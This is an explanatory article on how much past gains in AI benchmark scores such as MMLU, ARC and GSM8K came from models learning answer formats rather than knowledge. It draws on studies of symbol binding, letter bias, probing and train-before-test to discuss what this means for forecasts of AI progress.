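# How much past AI benchmark progress came from learning answer formats, and what that means for forecasts

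## Benchmark scores, answer formats and trend lines

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that researchers use to test and compare AI models. The usual score is the percentage a model gets right. Forecasters of AI progress fit a curve through the scores of successive models and extend it into the future. They assume that a higher score means a more capable model, which is mostly true. But every benchmark also requires answers in a particular format, such as a letter from A to D, and a model can score higher by getting better at using that format, without learning more about the subject.

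Format acquisition means learning to give answers in the form a test expects, which raises the score without adding knowledge of the subject. A knowledge gain is an improvement in accuracy that remains when the answer format changes. Forecasters need to know how much each contributed to past score increases, because models learn a given format only once.

### Models, compute and four benchmarks

A base model is a language model that its developer has so far trained only to predict text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If the passage is only a question, the model may continue with another question, since many documents do. Testers avoid this by placing solved examples before the question, a technique called few-shot prompting. In *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture from a course on training assistants, Lambert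 gives the standard number of examples as five for the benchmark MMLU and eight for GSM8K.

An assistant starts as a base model. Its developer then trains it on instructions paired with good replies and on human ratings of its own replies, until it answers questions directly. Developers train reasoning models further to write out long chains of steps before answering.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. A common rule of thumb estimates it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of training tokens. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) applies this rule to 56 base models. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented OpenAI's GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and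 was trained on 300 billion tokens. By this rule, its training compute was about 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Much of the evidence on formats comes from four benchmarks. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, which has 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. *Think you have Solved Question Answering?* (Clark, Cowhey and colleagues, 2018) introduced ARC, an easier set of 7,787 grade-school science questions. Its "Challenge" set contains the questions that two simple algorithms both got wrong. HellaSwag, introduced in *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), requires picking the most likely continuation of a described event. When it was released, people scored above 95% and the best models below 48%. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and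 colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which has about 8,500 grade-school math word problems with no answer options and is meant to test reasoning over several steps.

Random guessing on questions with four options scores 25% on average. A score near this chance level can mean that a model lacks the tested knowledge or that it cannot answer in the required format.

### One question in three formats

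Here is an invented multiple-choice question: which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar? The options are oxygen, carbon dioxide, nitrogen and hydrogen. The probabilities below are also invented, and all are for the same model.

In the cloze format the model never sees the options. The whole prompt, usually after a few solved examples in the same layout, is this:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
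Answer:
```

The tester appends one option, runs the model over the full string, and reads off the probability the model gave to each token of the option in the light of everything before it. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, who maintain a widely used testing program, set the calculation out as a sum of logarithms:

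log P(option | question) = log P(first token | question) + log P(second token | question, first token) + …

The tester repeats this for every option, and the option with the highest total counts as the model's answer. Each extra token can only lower the total, so long options are at a disadvantage. Length normalisation is meant to remove this disadvantage by dividing the total by the number of tokens or characters in the option.

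| Option | Tokens | Probability | Log probability | Per token | Per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| oxygen | 1 | 0.200 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.27 |
| carbon dioxide | 2 | 0.144 | −1.94 | −0.97 | −0.14 |
| nitrogen | 1 | 0.050 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −0.37 |
| hydrogen | 1 | 0.020 | −3.91 | −3.91 | −0.49 |

On the raw log probability the model answers oxygen and is wrong. Per token or per character, it answers carbon dioxide and is right. (The probabilities do not add up to one because the model could have continued with any other text.)

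For most tasks, Brown and colleagues compared probabilities per token. On ARC and two other datasets, they got better results by dividing each option's probability by its probability after "Answer:" alone, without the question. This corrects for some phrases being common whatever the question. If our model gives oxygen a probability of 0.0004 and carbon dioxide 0.0001 without the question, the ratios are 500 and 1,440, so carbon dioxide again scores higher.

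Each of these corrections favors some answers over others. "Carbon dioxide" scores well per token partly because "dioxide" is easy to predict after "carbon", which has nothing to do with plants. If the correct answer were oxygen, the same effect could lead the model to choose the wrong one. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a proposed standard for testing base models, compared four scoring methods on 15 models. Dividing by characters gave the best score on HellaSwag for every model, while the "Answer:" ratio was best on ARC-Challenge for two thirds of them.

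Cloze scoring has more serious problems than the effect of answer length. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (Robinson, Rytting and Wingate, 2022) argues that cloze scoring confuses how natural a phrase sounds with how good an answer it is, and that the model can't compare the candidates. An option such as "none of the above" makes no sense when the model can't see the other options.

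In the letter format the model sees everything:

```
The following are multiple choice questions (with answers) about biology.

Question: Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
 A. oxygen
 B. carbon dioxide
 C. nitrogen
 D. hydrogen
Answer:
```

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote the opening line for MMLU, along with the scoring rule, which compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the highest. Answer length no longer affects the score, since every label is a single token. Suppose the model gives A 0.31, B 0.27, C 0.22 and D 0.18. Its answer is then A, oxygen, and it loses the point it won under normalised cloze scoring. Its knowledge of plants is the same as before, but it lacks a reliable way to carry its preference for carbon dioxide over to the letter B, a step that researchers call symbol binding.

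In the generative format the model writes free text, and someone or something has to grade it:

```
Which gas do plants take in from the air to make sugar?
Reason briefly, then finish with the words "The answer is" and the name of the gas.
```

Benchmarks usually grade with an answer extractor, a program that finds the final answer in the model's text and checks it against the key. If a model writes only that leaves absorb carbon dioxide and use sunlight to turn it into sugar, a person would mark that correct, but an extractor that searches for "The answer is" would find nothing and record a zero. Lambert cites a survey in which formatting mismatches cut a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

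Many companies sell access to a model without revealing its token probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues point out, so outside testers can use only the generative format. According to Lambert, sampling a full response and extracting the answer has been standard for assistants since about 2024. Some prompts combine formats. The MMLU prompt for Tülu 3, an open assistant from 2024, lists lettered options, asks for concise reasoning, and requires a closing sentence that contains a letter, so a model must both match its answer to a letter and end its response as instructed.

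The answer format changes real models' scores as much as it changed the invented model's. On ARC-Challenge, Biderman and colleagues measured Falcon-7B at 40.2% in the cloze format and 25.9%, about chance, in the letter format. Mistral-7B, which is of similar size and also from 2023, rose from 50.1% in the cloze format to 72.4% in the letter format. Its lead over Falcon-7B is therefore 9.9 points in the cloze format and 46.5 in the letter format, so a trend line through the two models would be more than four times as steep in the letter format.

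The most informative answer format changes with the model, so using one format for every model does not solve the problem. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compared test setups on 26 small base models in four languages and on three larger ones. Cloze scoring tracked training progress better in the small models, while the letter format became increasingly competitive in the large ones. A long trend series usually begins with weak models and ends with strong ones, so the most informative format changes somewhere along the series.

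### MMLU from 43.9% to saturation

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020, answering by letter after seeing five solved examples. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score 89.8%. The three smaller versions of GPT-3 that they tested, with up to 13 billion parameters, all scored within about a percentage point of chance. On HellaSwag, small models already scored well above chance and improved steadily with size. MMLU is certainly harder, which at the time seemed to explain the difference, but the formats also differed, since HellaSwag was usually scored by cloze.

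In the original results, UnifiedQA, an 11-billion-parameter model trained on other question-answering datasets, scored 48.9% and beat a GPT-3 model sixteen times its size. Familiarity with the format may explain some of this advantage, but the training may also have taught UnifiedQA some facts, so the result doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the format.

*From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) lists later MMLU scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in March 2023, 88.7% for GPT-4o in May 2024 and 91.8% for OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in December 2024. The o1 score, the last in the series, is above the expert estimate. Sites that track benchmarks now label MMLU saturated and exclude it from their composite scores. Lambert puts the practical ceiling of most benchmarks at 90 to 95% because some of the official answers are wrong, so scores had little room left to rise.

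These four or five scores may not all have been measured the same way. Kaliaperumal's table lists five-shot prompting for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but no setting for the two later models, which date from the years when testers were moving to generated answers.

### From scores to a forecast

A percentage cannot rise in a straight line for long, because it stops at 100. Forecasters therefore often convert each score into odds, the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the odds. The line becomes an S-curve when converted back into percentages. Kaliaperumal fitted 14 scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, against release dates from October 2024 to July 2026, and found that the odds of success grew about 5.8-fold a year.

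The same arithmetic can be applied to MMLU using only two points. GPT-3's odds were 0.78 in May 2020 and GPT-4's were 6.35 in March 2023, so the odds grew 2.1 times a year. Extending that line to December 2024 gives odds of about 23, or a score of 96%, but the actual score was 91.8%. Faulty questions could explain some of the shortfall, and two points are too few for a reliable fit, but a forecaster could not have told from the calculation whether the projection would be too high or too low.

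The other common horizontal axis is training compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues build their analysis on a curve of this shape:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c)

Here C is training compute, r is the chance level and c is a threshold. Below the threshold, accuracy stays at r. Above it, accuracy rises by a fixed amount, set by α, with each tenfold increase in compute. A forecaster who knows how much training compute the next models will use can predict their scores from the line.

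Neither method accounts for why past scores rose. Suppose that knowledge adds 4 points a year to a benchmark score, and that during the two years a forecaster studies, models also learn to answer by letter, which adds a one-time 10 points. Scores rise by 18 points over the two years, so the fitted slope is 9 points a year. The forecast for the next three years is then a gain of 27 points, but knowledge will add only 12. The format share, meaning the fraction of a reported gain that disappears when testers control for format, is 10/18, or 56%. If the models had learned the letter format before the two years began, the fitted slope would have been the correct 4 points a year.

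Gu and colleagues tested OLMo-7B-0424, an open base model, on MMLU throughout its training, using both letter and cloze formats. Letter scores stayed at chance until roughly 400 billion training tokens, then overtook the cloze scores, which had been rising since early in training. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that newer base models outscored older ones of equal compute on MMLU and GSM8K until both were trained on the same task-relevant data.

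Published scores can also jump without any learning when testers switch formats partway through a series. Early reports on ARC-Challenge mostly used cloze scoring, while reports on stronger models moved to answering by letter, often under the same benchmark name. Gu and colleagues found two published results for Llama 3 8B, 60.2% with cloze scoring and 78.6% by letter, both with 25 solved examples. Anyone who compared older models' cloze scores with Llama 3's letter score would have counted 18 points that came from the prompt as progress.

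Learning answer formats could keep raising scores, though. A model can learn each format only once, but benchmarks keep changing, and developers who trained their models to answer by letter can train them for new formats too. If they do so at a steady pace, forecasts of scores could be fairly accurate, but forecasts of what models know or can do outside the test would still be too high.

### How contamination differs

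Contamination is the presence of a benchmark's own questions or answers in a model's training data. Like learning the answer format, it can raise a score without a matching gain in ability. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes the same effect on trends, with apparent progress on the benchmark diverging from progress in the underlying skill. But a model can learn the format without having seen any of the benchmark's questions, by training on others laid out in the same way.

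Researchers treat contamination as a fault to prevent. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's training data, missed some because of a bug, and could not afford to retrain the model. Researchers are more accepting of practice with a test's format. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this training on the test task and consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable. The term means using knowledge about the kind of task during training, but not the test questions themselves. Developers do this openly by mixing instructions and question-and-answer templates into the text a base model learns from. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) lists other ways scores can rise without memorisation, including better prompts, stronger tools and updated graders.

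Memorised questions and learned answer formats also need different tests. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compares each question in its original wording with a paraphrase that tests the same skill. A model that memorised the published question does better on the original. A model that has the skill does equally well on both, but so does one that has only become good at answering by letter, because the paraphrase also asks for a letter. Scoring the same questions in cloze form would detect that model, but could miss one that had memorised the wording of the answers, because it can assign those words a high probability even when the options aren't shown.

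## What a model learns when it learns to answer by letter

The model in the plant question ranked carbon dioxide highest but answered A, oxygen. To answer by letter, a model has to evaluate each option, choose one, link it to its label, and give that label the highest probability. Only the first two steps require knowledge of plants. The third step, called symbol binding, is the same in biology, law and history, so a model that can't do it scores near chance in all three, however much it has learned about them.

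### Moving the options around

Robinson and colleagues introduced the term in 2022, along with a test of binding that works even when the model doesn't know the answers. The tester asks one question with its options in every possible order, which for four options means 24 orders, and records which option the model picks each time, ignoring the letter. The score is the share of orders that led to the most common pick. A model that sticks to one option throughout scores 100%, even if that option is wrong. A model that always answers A scores 25%, because each option stands at A in six of the 24 orders. (Random picks would score somewhat higher, since the most common of 24 random picks usually comes up more than six times.)

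The test used 100 science questions from a dataset called OpenBookQA. GPT-2 scored close to 25%. Codex and the largest InstructGPT model scored far higher, and GPT-3 scored only about half as high as those two. On one question, GPT-3 answered A both when A was pizza and when A was French beans. OpenAI had made Codex by training GPT-3 further on computer code, which teaches little school science. Yet on OpenBookQA, Codex beat GPT-3 by 8 points under the best cloze scoring and by 42 points when the models answered by letter.

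A model that is poor at binding letters to answers must still output a letter, and it often favors the same one. In an example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), the small model Phi-3-mini was asked which type of energy a radiator gives off: heat, light, solar or electrical. It answered A in all four orders tried, so it was right only when heat was at A. When heat was at B, C or D, that option still received 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32 of the probability, respectively, and nearly all the rest went to the option at A. Phi-3-mini could tell heat from the other two options, but its bias toward A was stronger.

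Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, treat this pull as a separate factor:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option beside that letter)

The prior is the probability the model would give a letter regardless of the option beside it. In the plant question, the model gave A to D probabilities of 0.31, 0.27, 0.22 and 0.18. Suppose its priors are 0.35, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.18. Dividing each probability by its prior gives 0.89, 1.08, 1.00 and 1.00, so carbon dioxide now has the highest score. To estimate the priors, Zheng and colleagues rotate the options so that each appears beside each letter once. The model's beliefs about the options then contribute equally to every letter's average log probability, and any remaining difference between the averages comes from the prior. The method assumes that the prior and the beliefs don't affect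 each other, which simplifies the calculation but may not be true.

The bias can change scores substantially. Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, including LLaMA-30B, which scored 53.1% on MMLU with the answers in their original places, 68.2% with every correct answer moved to A, and 41.2% with every correct answer moved to D. They also checked whether the bias was toward the letter or the place in the list. Scrambling the letters, so that B might label the first option, changed the bias very little. Removing the letters usually reduced it, so most of the bias was toward the letter itself.

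Letter frequency in ordinary English is one likely cause of models' preference for certain answer letters. "A" and "I" often begin sentences, and *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that small models favored I over A when given both as labels. Frequency can't fully explain the preference, though, because GPT-3.5-turbo leaned toward C and B.

Large recent models have mostly lost the bias, at least in English. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, put the correct answer to every MMLU question at each letter in turn. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, accuracy differed by 56.9 points between the best and worst positions when the prompt contained five solved examples. For GPT-5.2 the difference was between 2.2 and 8.1 points, depending on the prompt, but in Chinese its accuracy still varied by 20.8 points. *AI Achieves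 a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports even steadier results on 1,037 questions from the US law school admission test, where shuffling the options moved GPT-5's accuracy from 98.8% to 98.7%. Better binding can therefore add very little to the strongest models' English scores, but a trend line that begins with GPT-3 includes most of the gain from past improvements in binding.

### Choosing first, labelling later

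Permutation tests examine only a model's inputs and outputs, but other researchers have studied the computation in between. A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every token, each layer updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and the final state determines the probabilities of the next token. Within each layer, components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens.

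*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) studied three small open models, Olmo 7B Instruct, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 1.5B. It used questions that contain their own answers, so that they required binding but almost no knowledge. One example is "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colors. Every model tested could write the correct color 100% of the time, so a wrong letter points to a failure to bind the color to its letter.

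Their main method is activation patching. They ran the same question twice, with the correct answer at A and then at B, and copied the hidden state of one layer from the second run into the first. If the model's answer flips from A to B, that layer already contains the choice. In Olmo, which has 32 layers, copying from any layer before the 24th left the answer unchanged, but copying from the 24th flipped it. A single attention head caused most of that effect. The same layer mattered on HellaSwag, where Olmo is much less accurate, so the model seems to use the same components to produce the letter across tasks.

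Olmo needed more layers to settle on labels that are rare in exams. When the options were labeled Q, Z, R and X, its middle layers first raised the probabilities of A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt, and the model switched to the right letters only at layer 29. This suggests that part of what Olmo had learned was specific to the usual exam layout.

Wiegreffe and colleagues also tested Olmo's base model at different points in its training. Its accuracy on the color questions rose from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, out of about 652,000. It still did poorly on harder datasets at that point. A sudden gain in binding like this one could explain the late jump in MMLU letter scores that Gu and colleagues saw in a related Olmo model, even if that model's knowledge grew steadily.

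If binding is a separate step, the model should choose an option before it chooses a letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, tested this in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using 2,365 four-option questions from the easy part of ARC. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict one piece of information from a hidden state, on 90% of the questions and tested them on the rest. A probe could identify the option the model would choose at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". Near the answer itself, probes could identify that option only in late layers.

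On a normal question, however, the second option is always labeled "B", so the probes could have been detecting either the position or the letter. Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters at random, kept the options in the same order, and reused the probes without retraining. At the line break, the probes still identified the winning option's position in the middle layers but failed to predict its new letter at any layer. Just before the answer, late layers encoded the letter instead of the position.

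A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so they also ran patching experiments. They scored each patch from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the original answer fully restored). Replacing the winner signal at the line break had almost no effect, but replacing it at the last token before the answer brought the score above 1. A probe can therefore read the early choice, but this experiment doesn't show that the choice controls the output. Some information tied to the label is also apparently present while the model is still reading the options, which makes the division even less clear. A simpler signal, marking whether a given option is right, restored Llama's answer when they transferred it between options with the same letter (0.87) but not between options with the same content (−0.01).

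Research on misleading text also supports a separate copying step. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, found a few attention heads in the middle layers of four model families that strongly influence which option a model picks. These heads copy whichever option they attend to rather than evaluating the options, and a persuasive passage can redirect them to a wrong one. All of these studies used fairly small models on short questions, and none shows how a reasoning model picks its letter after pages of text. But they all indicate that a model can identify the right option and still output the wrong letter.

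### Learning how to retrieve a fact before learning the fact

If format and knowledge are separate, it should be possible to teach one without the other. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) did this in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, using Pythia-410M, a small open model, and invented countries and capitals. In the first stage, they trained one copy of the model on 1,000 facts written only as statements, such as "The capital of A is B," and another copy on the same facts in five forms, including a question, a dialogue and an instruction. In the second stage, they trained both copies identically on 1,000 new facts, all written as statements.

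Both copies could then complete the new statements, with accuracies of 99.5% and 99.7%. Jang and colleagues next tested them on a list form that had not appeared in either training stage, "- Capital of X:". The copy that had seen only statements got 0.0% right, and the copy that had seen five forms got 97.7%. Training the statement-only copy four times as long on the new facts left it at 0.0%. It had still stored the facts, though. When Jang and colleagues adjusted its hidden state just before the answer, its accuracy on the list form rose to 92.1%.

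First-stage training raised accuracy on the list form to 63.9% even when it paired countries with the wrong capitals, and to 90.0% when it used currencies instead of capitals. Wrong capitals can't teach a model anything true about the new countries, so the first gain came almost entirely from learning the format.

The benefit of varied practice did not carry over to every form. The copy with varied practice reached only 16.5% and 22.7% on two test forms that shared no pair of consecutive tokens with the practice forms. Linking a letter to an option is also a different skill from completing a list entry, so the sizes of these effects are weak evidence about MMLU. The experiment does show that a model can score zero in one format and still have near-perfect recall in another.

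### Six ways of asking for 230 facts

Jang and colleagues chose what their models would practise, but ordinary training mixes facts and formats. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) studied ordinary training in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*. They took 230 facts, 46 for each of five relations: a country's capital, a country's official language, a landmark's country, the city of a company's headquarters, and the instrument a musician plays. They asked for each fact in six ways, with ten wordings of each, at 105 checkpoints (saved stages) of OLMo-3-7B. A hundred checkpoints came from the main pretraining stage, two from later pretraining stages, and three from the training that turned the model into an assistant.

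The multiple-choice questions label the options with numbers instead of letters, but the model has to match options to labels in the same way. A fact counts as available through a way of asking once the model's average probability for the correct answer, adjusted for chance, exceeds 0.6. A way of asking counts as learned once at least 25% of the facts are available through it.

If all six drew on one common store of facts, a fact available in one of them should be available in any other that the model has already learned. Elhelo and colleagues turn this into a deadline:

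expected step = the later of (the fact first becomes available some other way; the model learns this way of asking)

Suppose the model can complete "The capital city of France is" at step 80,000 and learns multiple choice at step 99,000. It should then be able to pick Paris from a list by step 99,000. After cases that couldn't test this prediction were removed, such as facts the model could no longer give when asked in any other way, 1,031 pairs remained, each combining a fact with a way of asking for it.

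| Way of asking | Model learns it at | Pairs tested | Available by the expected step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete a sentence | 70,000 steps | 135 | 31.9% |
| Fill in a blank | 70,000 steps | 175 | 47.4% |
| Open question | 85,000 steps | 163 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | 99,000 steps | 148 | 72.3% |
| Pick the wrong option | 868,000 steps | 191 | 41.9% |
| True or false | last pretraining stage | 219 | 65.3% |

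Overall, 47.9% of the pairs missed the deadline, compared with 50.3% for a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family. The definitions may explain some of these misses. A way of asking counts as learned even if up to three quarters of the facts still can't be retrieved through it, so some misses could reflect a half-learned format rather than a separately stored fact. A fact also counts as missing if its probability stays just below 0.6. Changing that threshold to 0.4 or 0.8 hardly affected the smaller model's failure rate, but at 0.8 the larger model's rate fell to 33.5%.

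A second test doesn't rely on these thresholds. It splits the log probability of each correct answer into parts:

log P = average + fact + way of asking + interaction + wording

The fact term covers how well the model knows that fact in general, and the next term how well it handles that way of asking in general. The interaction is what remains when a particular fact is unusually easy or hard to get in a particular way, for instance when Paris comes out in open questions but not in multiple choice, while another capital does the opposite. With one common store, the interaction should be zero. Elhelo and colleagues rejected that at every checkpoint. Their breakdown also shows how the balance changed during training:

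| Share of variance due to | About 14,000 steps | End of main pretraining | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Way of asking | 84% | 60% | 3% |
| Fact | 3% | 10% | 35% |
| Interaction | 4% | 10% | 23% |
| Wording | 9% | 19% | 39% |

The final column covers only five ways of asking, because sentence completion doesn't suit an assistant. Early on, whether the model answered correctly depended mostly on how it was asked. By the end, the general effect of format had nearly vanished, but the interaction between format and fact had grown to 23%, about two thirds the size of the effect of the facts themselves. Small changes of wording within a single format mattered even more.

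Facts also carried over better from tasks where the model produces the answer than from multiple-choice tasks. A fact that first became available through a task of the first kind was available on time in other tasks in 40% to 90% of cases, leaving aside true-or-false questions. For facts that first became available through one of the two multiple-choice tasks, the range was 3% to 42%. This makes sense because recognising Paris in a list takes less knowledge than producing it. A gain that appears only in letter scores is therefore weaker evidence of usable knowledge than an equal gain in written answers.

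Elhelo and colleagues then searched four other models for the components behind each pairing of a fact with a way of asking about it. In tests on official languages with OLMo-2-7B, switching off a small set of components cut accuracy on one fact, asked about in one way, by 29% to 89%. Accuracy changed by at most 8% on the same fact asked about in other ways and on other facts asked about in the same way. The search was designed to find such sets, so finding them doesn't mean that the model stores a complete copy of the fact for every format. The models lost much less accuracy when they reasoned step by step before answering, apparently because reasoning lets them reach the fact in another way.

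Similar answer formats also seem to draw partly on the same knowledge, though they share less of it the more they differ. *From Parameters to Answers* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to name Kenya's continent as "Africa", as "African" or as an arbitrary code such as "dax". A change to the stored association carried over from nouns to adjectives, but the transfer reached its limit with the arbitrary codes.

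### Can knowledge be measured without a format?

These results are a problem for any attempt to subtract the effect of format from a benchmark score. If a model can produce a fact in one format but not in another, there is no single amount of knowledge left after the subtraction. That amount depends on which other format the tester uses for comparison.

Take two invented models tested on the same questions:

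| Format | Older model | Newer model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Cloze | 40% | 55% | 15 points |
| Generative | 35% | 60% | 25 points |

With cloze scores as the control, 25 of the 40 points gained by letter are attributed to format, a format share of 63%. With generative scores as the control, 15 points are, a share of 38%. Both calculations are correct. A format share means little unless the control format is named, and even then the control format requires skills of its own that a model must learn. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also distinguishes facts that a model has encoded from facts that it can recall, and argues that recall is the bottleneck.

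A forecaster could reply that they don't need a pure measure of knowledge, only to know which gains remain when the format changes. In the example, the newer model gains at least 15 points in all three formats, so a forecaster could estimate the knowledge gain at 15 to 25 points and treat the rest of the 40 as specific to answering by letter. A stricter version would count only the questions a model gets right in every format, because averages would hide cases where a model gains the same number of points in two formats but on different questions.

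The variance test supports this reply more than the 47.9% figure might suggest. For each format, the interaction terms add up to zero across all the facts, because any advantage they share is counted in that format's general effect. The interaction makes it hard to say whether a model knows a particular fact, but much of it cancels out in an average over many facts, such as a benchmark score. The cancellation is exact only for log probabilities, so some distortion remains in percentages of correct answers. The general effect of format doesn't cancel, and in OLMo-3 it fell from 84% of the variance to 3% during training. Changing the format should therefore alter the scores of early or weak models far more than those of strong ones.

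### Answering in the required format as a capability

Some researchers see the ability to answer by letter as worth having, not just as something to remove from a score. Wiegreffe and colleagues call answering multiple-choice questions "a key competence" of good language models. Robinson and colleagues suggest that training on code makes models better at linking letters to options, because programs constantly attach names to values and refer back to them. Code alone wasn't enough, however, since CodeParrot, a version of GPT-2 trained on code, did no better at this than GPT-2. This skill also helps a model follow a reference to "clause 4" in a contract or to a row in a table. And a hospital would have little use for a model that knows the right dose of a drug but can't enter it in the field its software expects.

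Some of the evidence points to a general skill. Wong and colleagues trained probes to spot correct options in science questions, and in the middle and late layers of both models, the probes worked perfectly on a color task without retraining. Most of the models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested on the color questions could also handle numbers and unusual letters as labels. Unlike memorised answers, a learned ability to bind options carries over from one subject to others.

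But a useful skill can still mislead forecasters, because a model gains it only once. Forecasters predicting how useful models will be at work should count the skill, and could track it separately with the color questions or the permutation test.

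## Comparing older and newer models after equal practice

Developers rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't tell how much a particular model has practiced on exam questions. Retraining every model on the same data would equalize practice, but it would be enormously expensive. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues instead give every model the same large amount of practice just before the test, which is cheaper and makes differences in earlier practice matter much less. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, 2,340 meters above sea level, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers let everyone train at altitude instead of banning it.

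Researchers now call this procedure train-before-test. The practice is a form of fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small, specialised dataset.

### Fifty-six models and one regression

The sample has 56 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues kept only models whose number of training tokens was public and whose technical reports mentioned no fine-tuning. The oldest, GPT-J, dates from March 2021, and the newest, the Qwen2 models, from June 2024. They split the sample at November 2023 because reports on models from late 2023 onward begin to mention training methods that resemble practice for benchmarks. Of the models, 34 are from before that month, 2 from the month itself, and 20 from 2024.

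Training compute can be estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens in 2023, which comes to 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Llama 3 8B, from 2024, has about a ninth as many parameters but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP. These estimates are close to equal, so a large difference in the two models' scores would need some explanation other than compute.

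To compare the two groups as a whole, they used the curve that links accuracy to compute and added a term for a model's age:

A = α × max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

Accuracy A, training compute C, the threshold c_e, the slope α and the chance level r are the same as before, with r at 0.25 on MMLU and 0 on GSM8K. The other symbols are new:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| N | 1 for a model from after the cutoff, 0 for an older one |
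| θ | the average advantage of newer models over older ones at equal compute |
| ε | random error |

The regression finds the values of α, c_e and θ that fit the 56 scores best. Everything else except the error is known in advance.

Suppose that α is 0.15, c_e is 22 and θ is 0.07 (all invented). A model with 13 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens used 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so log C is about 23.5. Its predicted MMLU accuracy is 0.25 + 0.15 × 1.5 = 0.475 if it is an older model, and 0.475 + 0.07 = 0.545 if it is a newer one. An older model would need 2.9 times as much compute to reach 0.545, because log C would have to rise by 0.07/0.15, or about 0.47. A forecaster who attributed θ to better training methods would conclude that developers had learned to use compute almost three times as efficiently.

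### The gap before and after practice

On ordinary scores, newer models led older ones of equal compute by about 7 points on MMLU (θ = 0.073) and 19 points on GSM8K (θ = 0.191). The curve accounted for more than 90% of the variation on both benchmarks. Models from one family share data and methods, so eight Pythia models are weaker evidence than eight unrelated ones. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore grouped models by family when they calculated the uncertainty, and both gaps were still statistically significant.

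They then had every model practise. For MMLU they used a training set distributed with the benchmark, made up of about 100,000 multiple-choice questions (30 million tokens) from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K they combined two collections of math problems with solutions, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math, which together have about 600,000 examples (200 million tokens). Each model went through the data three times. This is very little compared with pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Even for the Pythia models, which had the shortest pretraining in the sample at 300 billion tokens, the practice added only 0.03% more tokens for MMLU and 0.2% more for GSM8K.

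After practice, newer models scored 0.5 points lower than older ones on MMLU, and the gap on GSM8K was about the same size. Neither gap was statistically significant. Older models had gained much more from the practice, with many rising from chance to more than ten points above it. Newer models had gained little, as one would expect if they had already had similar practice.

Fine-tuning can also damage a model, so the gap could close just because the newer models got worse. At the standard learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training), the Qwen2 models and four others, all in the newer group, lost accuracy. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues lowered the rate for these models. They also ran a check that deliberately favored the newer models by giving each one the best of five learning rates on MMLU, while the older ones kept their original rates. The gap moved only from −0.5 to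 +0.5 points.

Moving the November cutoff also makes little difference. With a cutoff in September 2023, the newer models led by 7.4 points on MMLU and 15.8 on GSM8K before practice. With a cutoff in January 2024, they led by 5.6 and 14.6. Practice reduced all four gaps to 1.4 points or less.

### Giving practice only to the older models

If practice explains the newer models' lead, giving some older models practice should produce a similar lead over the rest. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues copied each older model that had used at least as much compute as the smallest newer one, then trained only the copies on the practice data, for a single pass. The copies beat the originals by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. These gaps are slightly larger than the newer models' actual leads of 7 and 19 points, perhaps because some of the newer models had received no practice. When originals and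 copies both received further practice, the gaps fell to 0.6 points.

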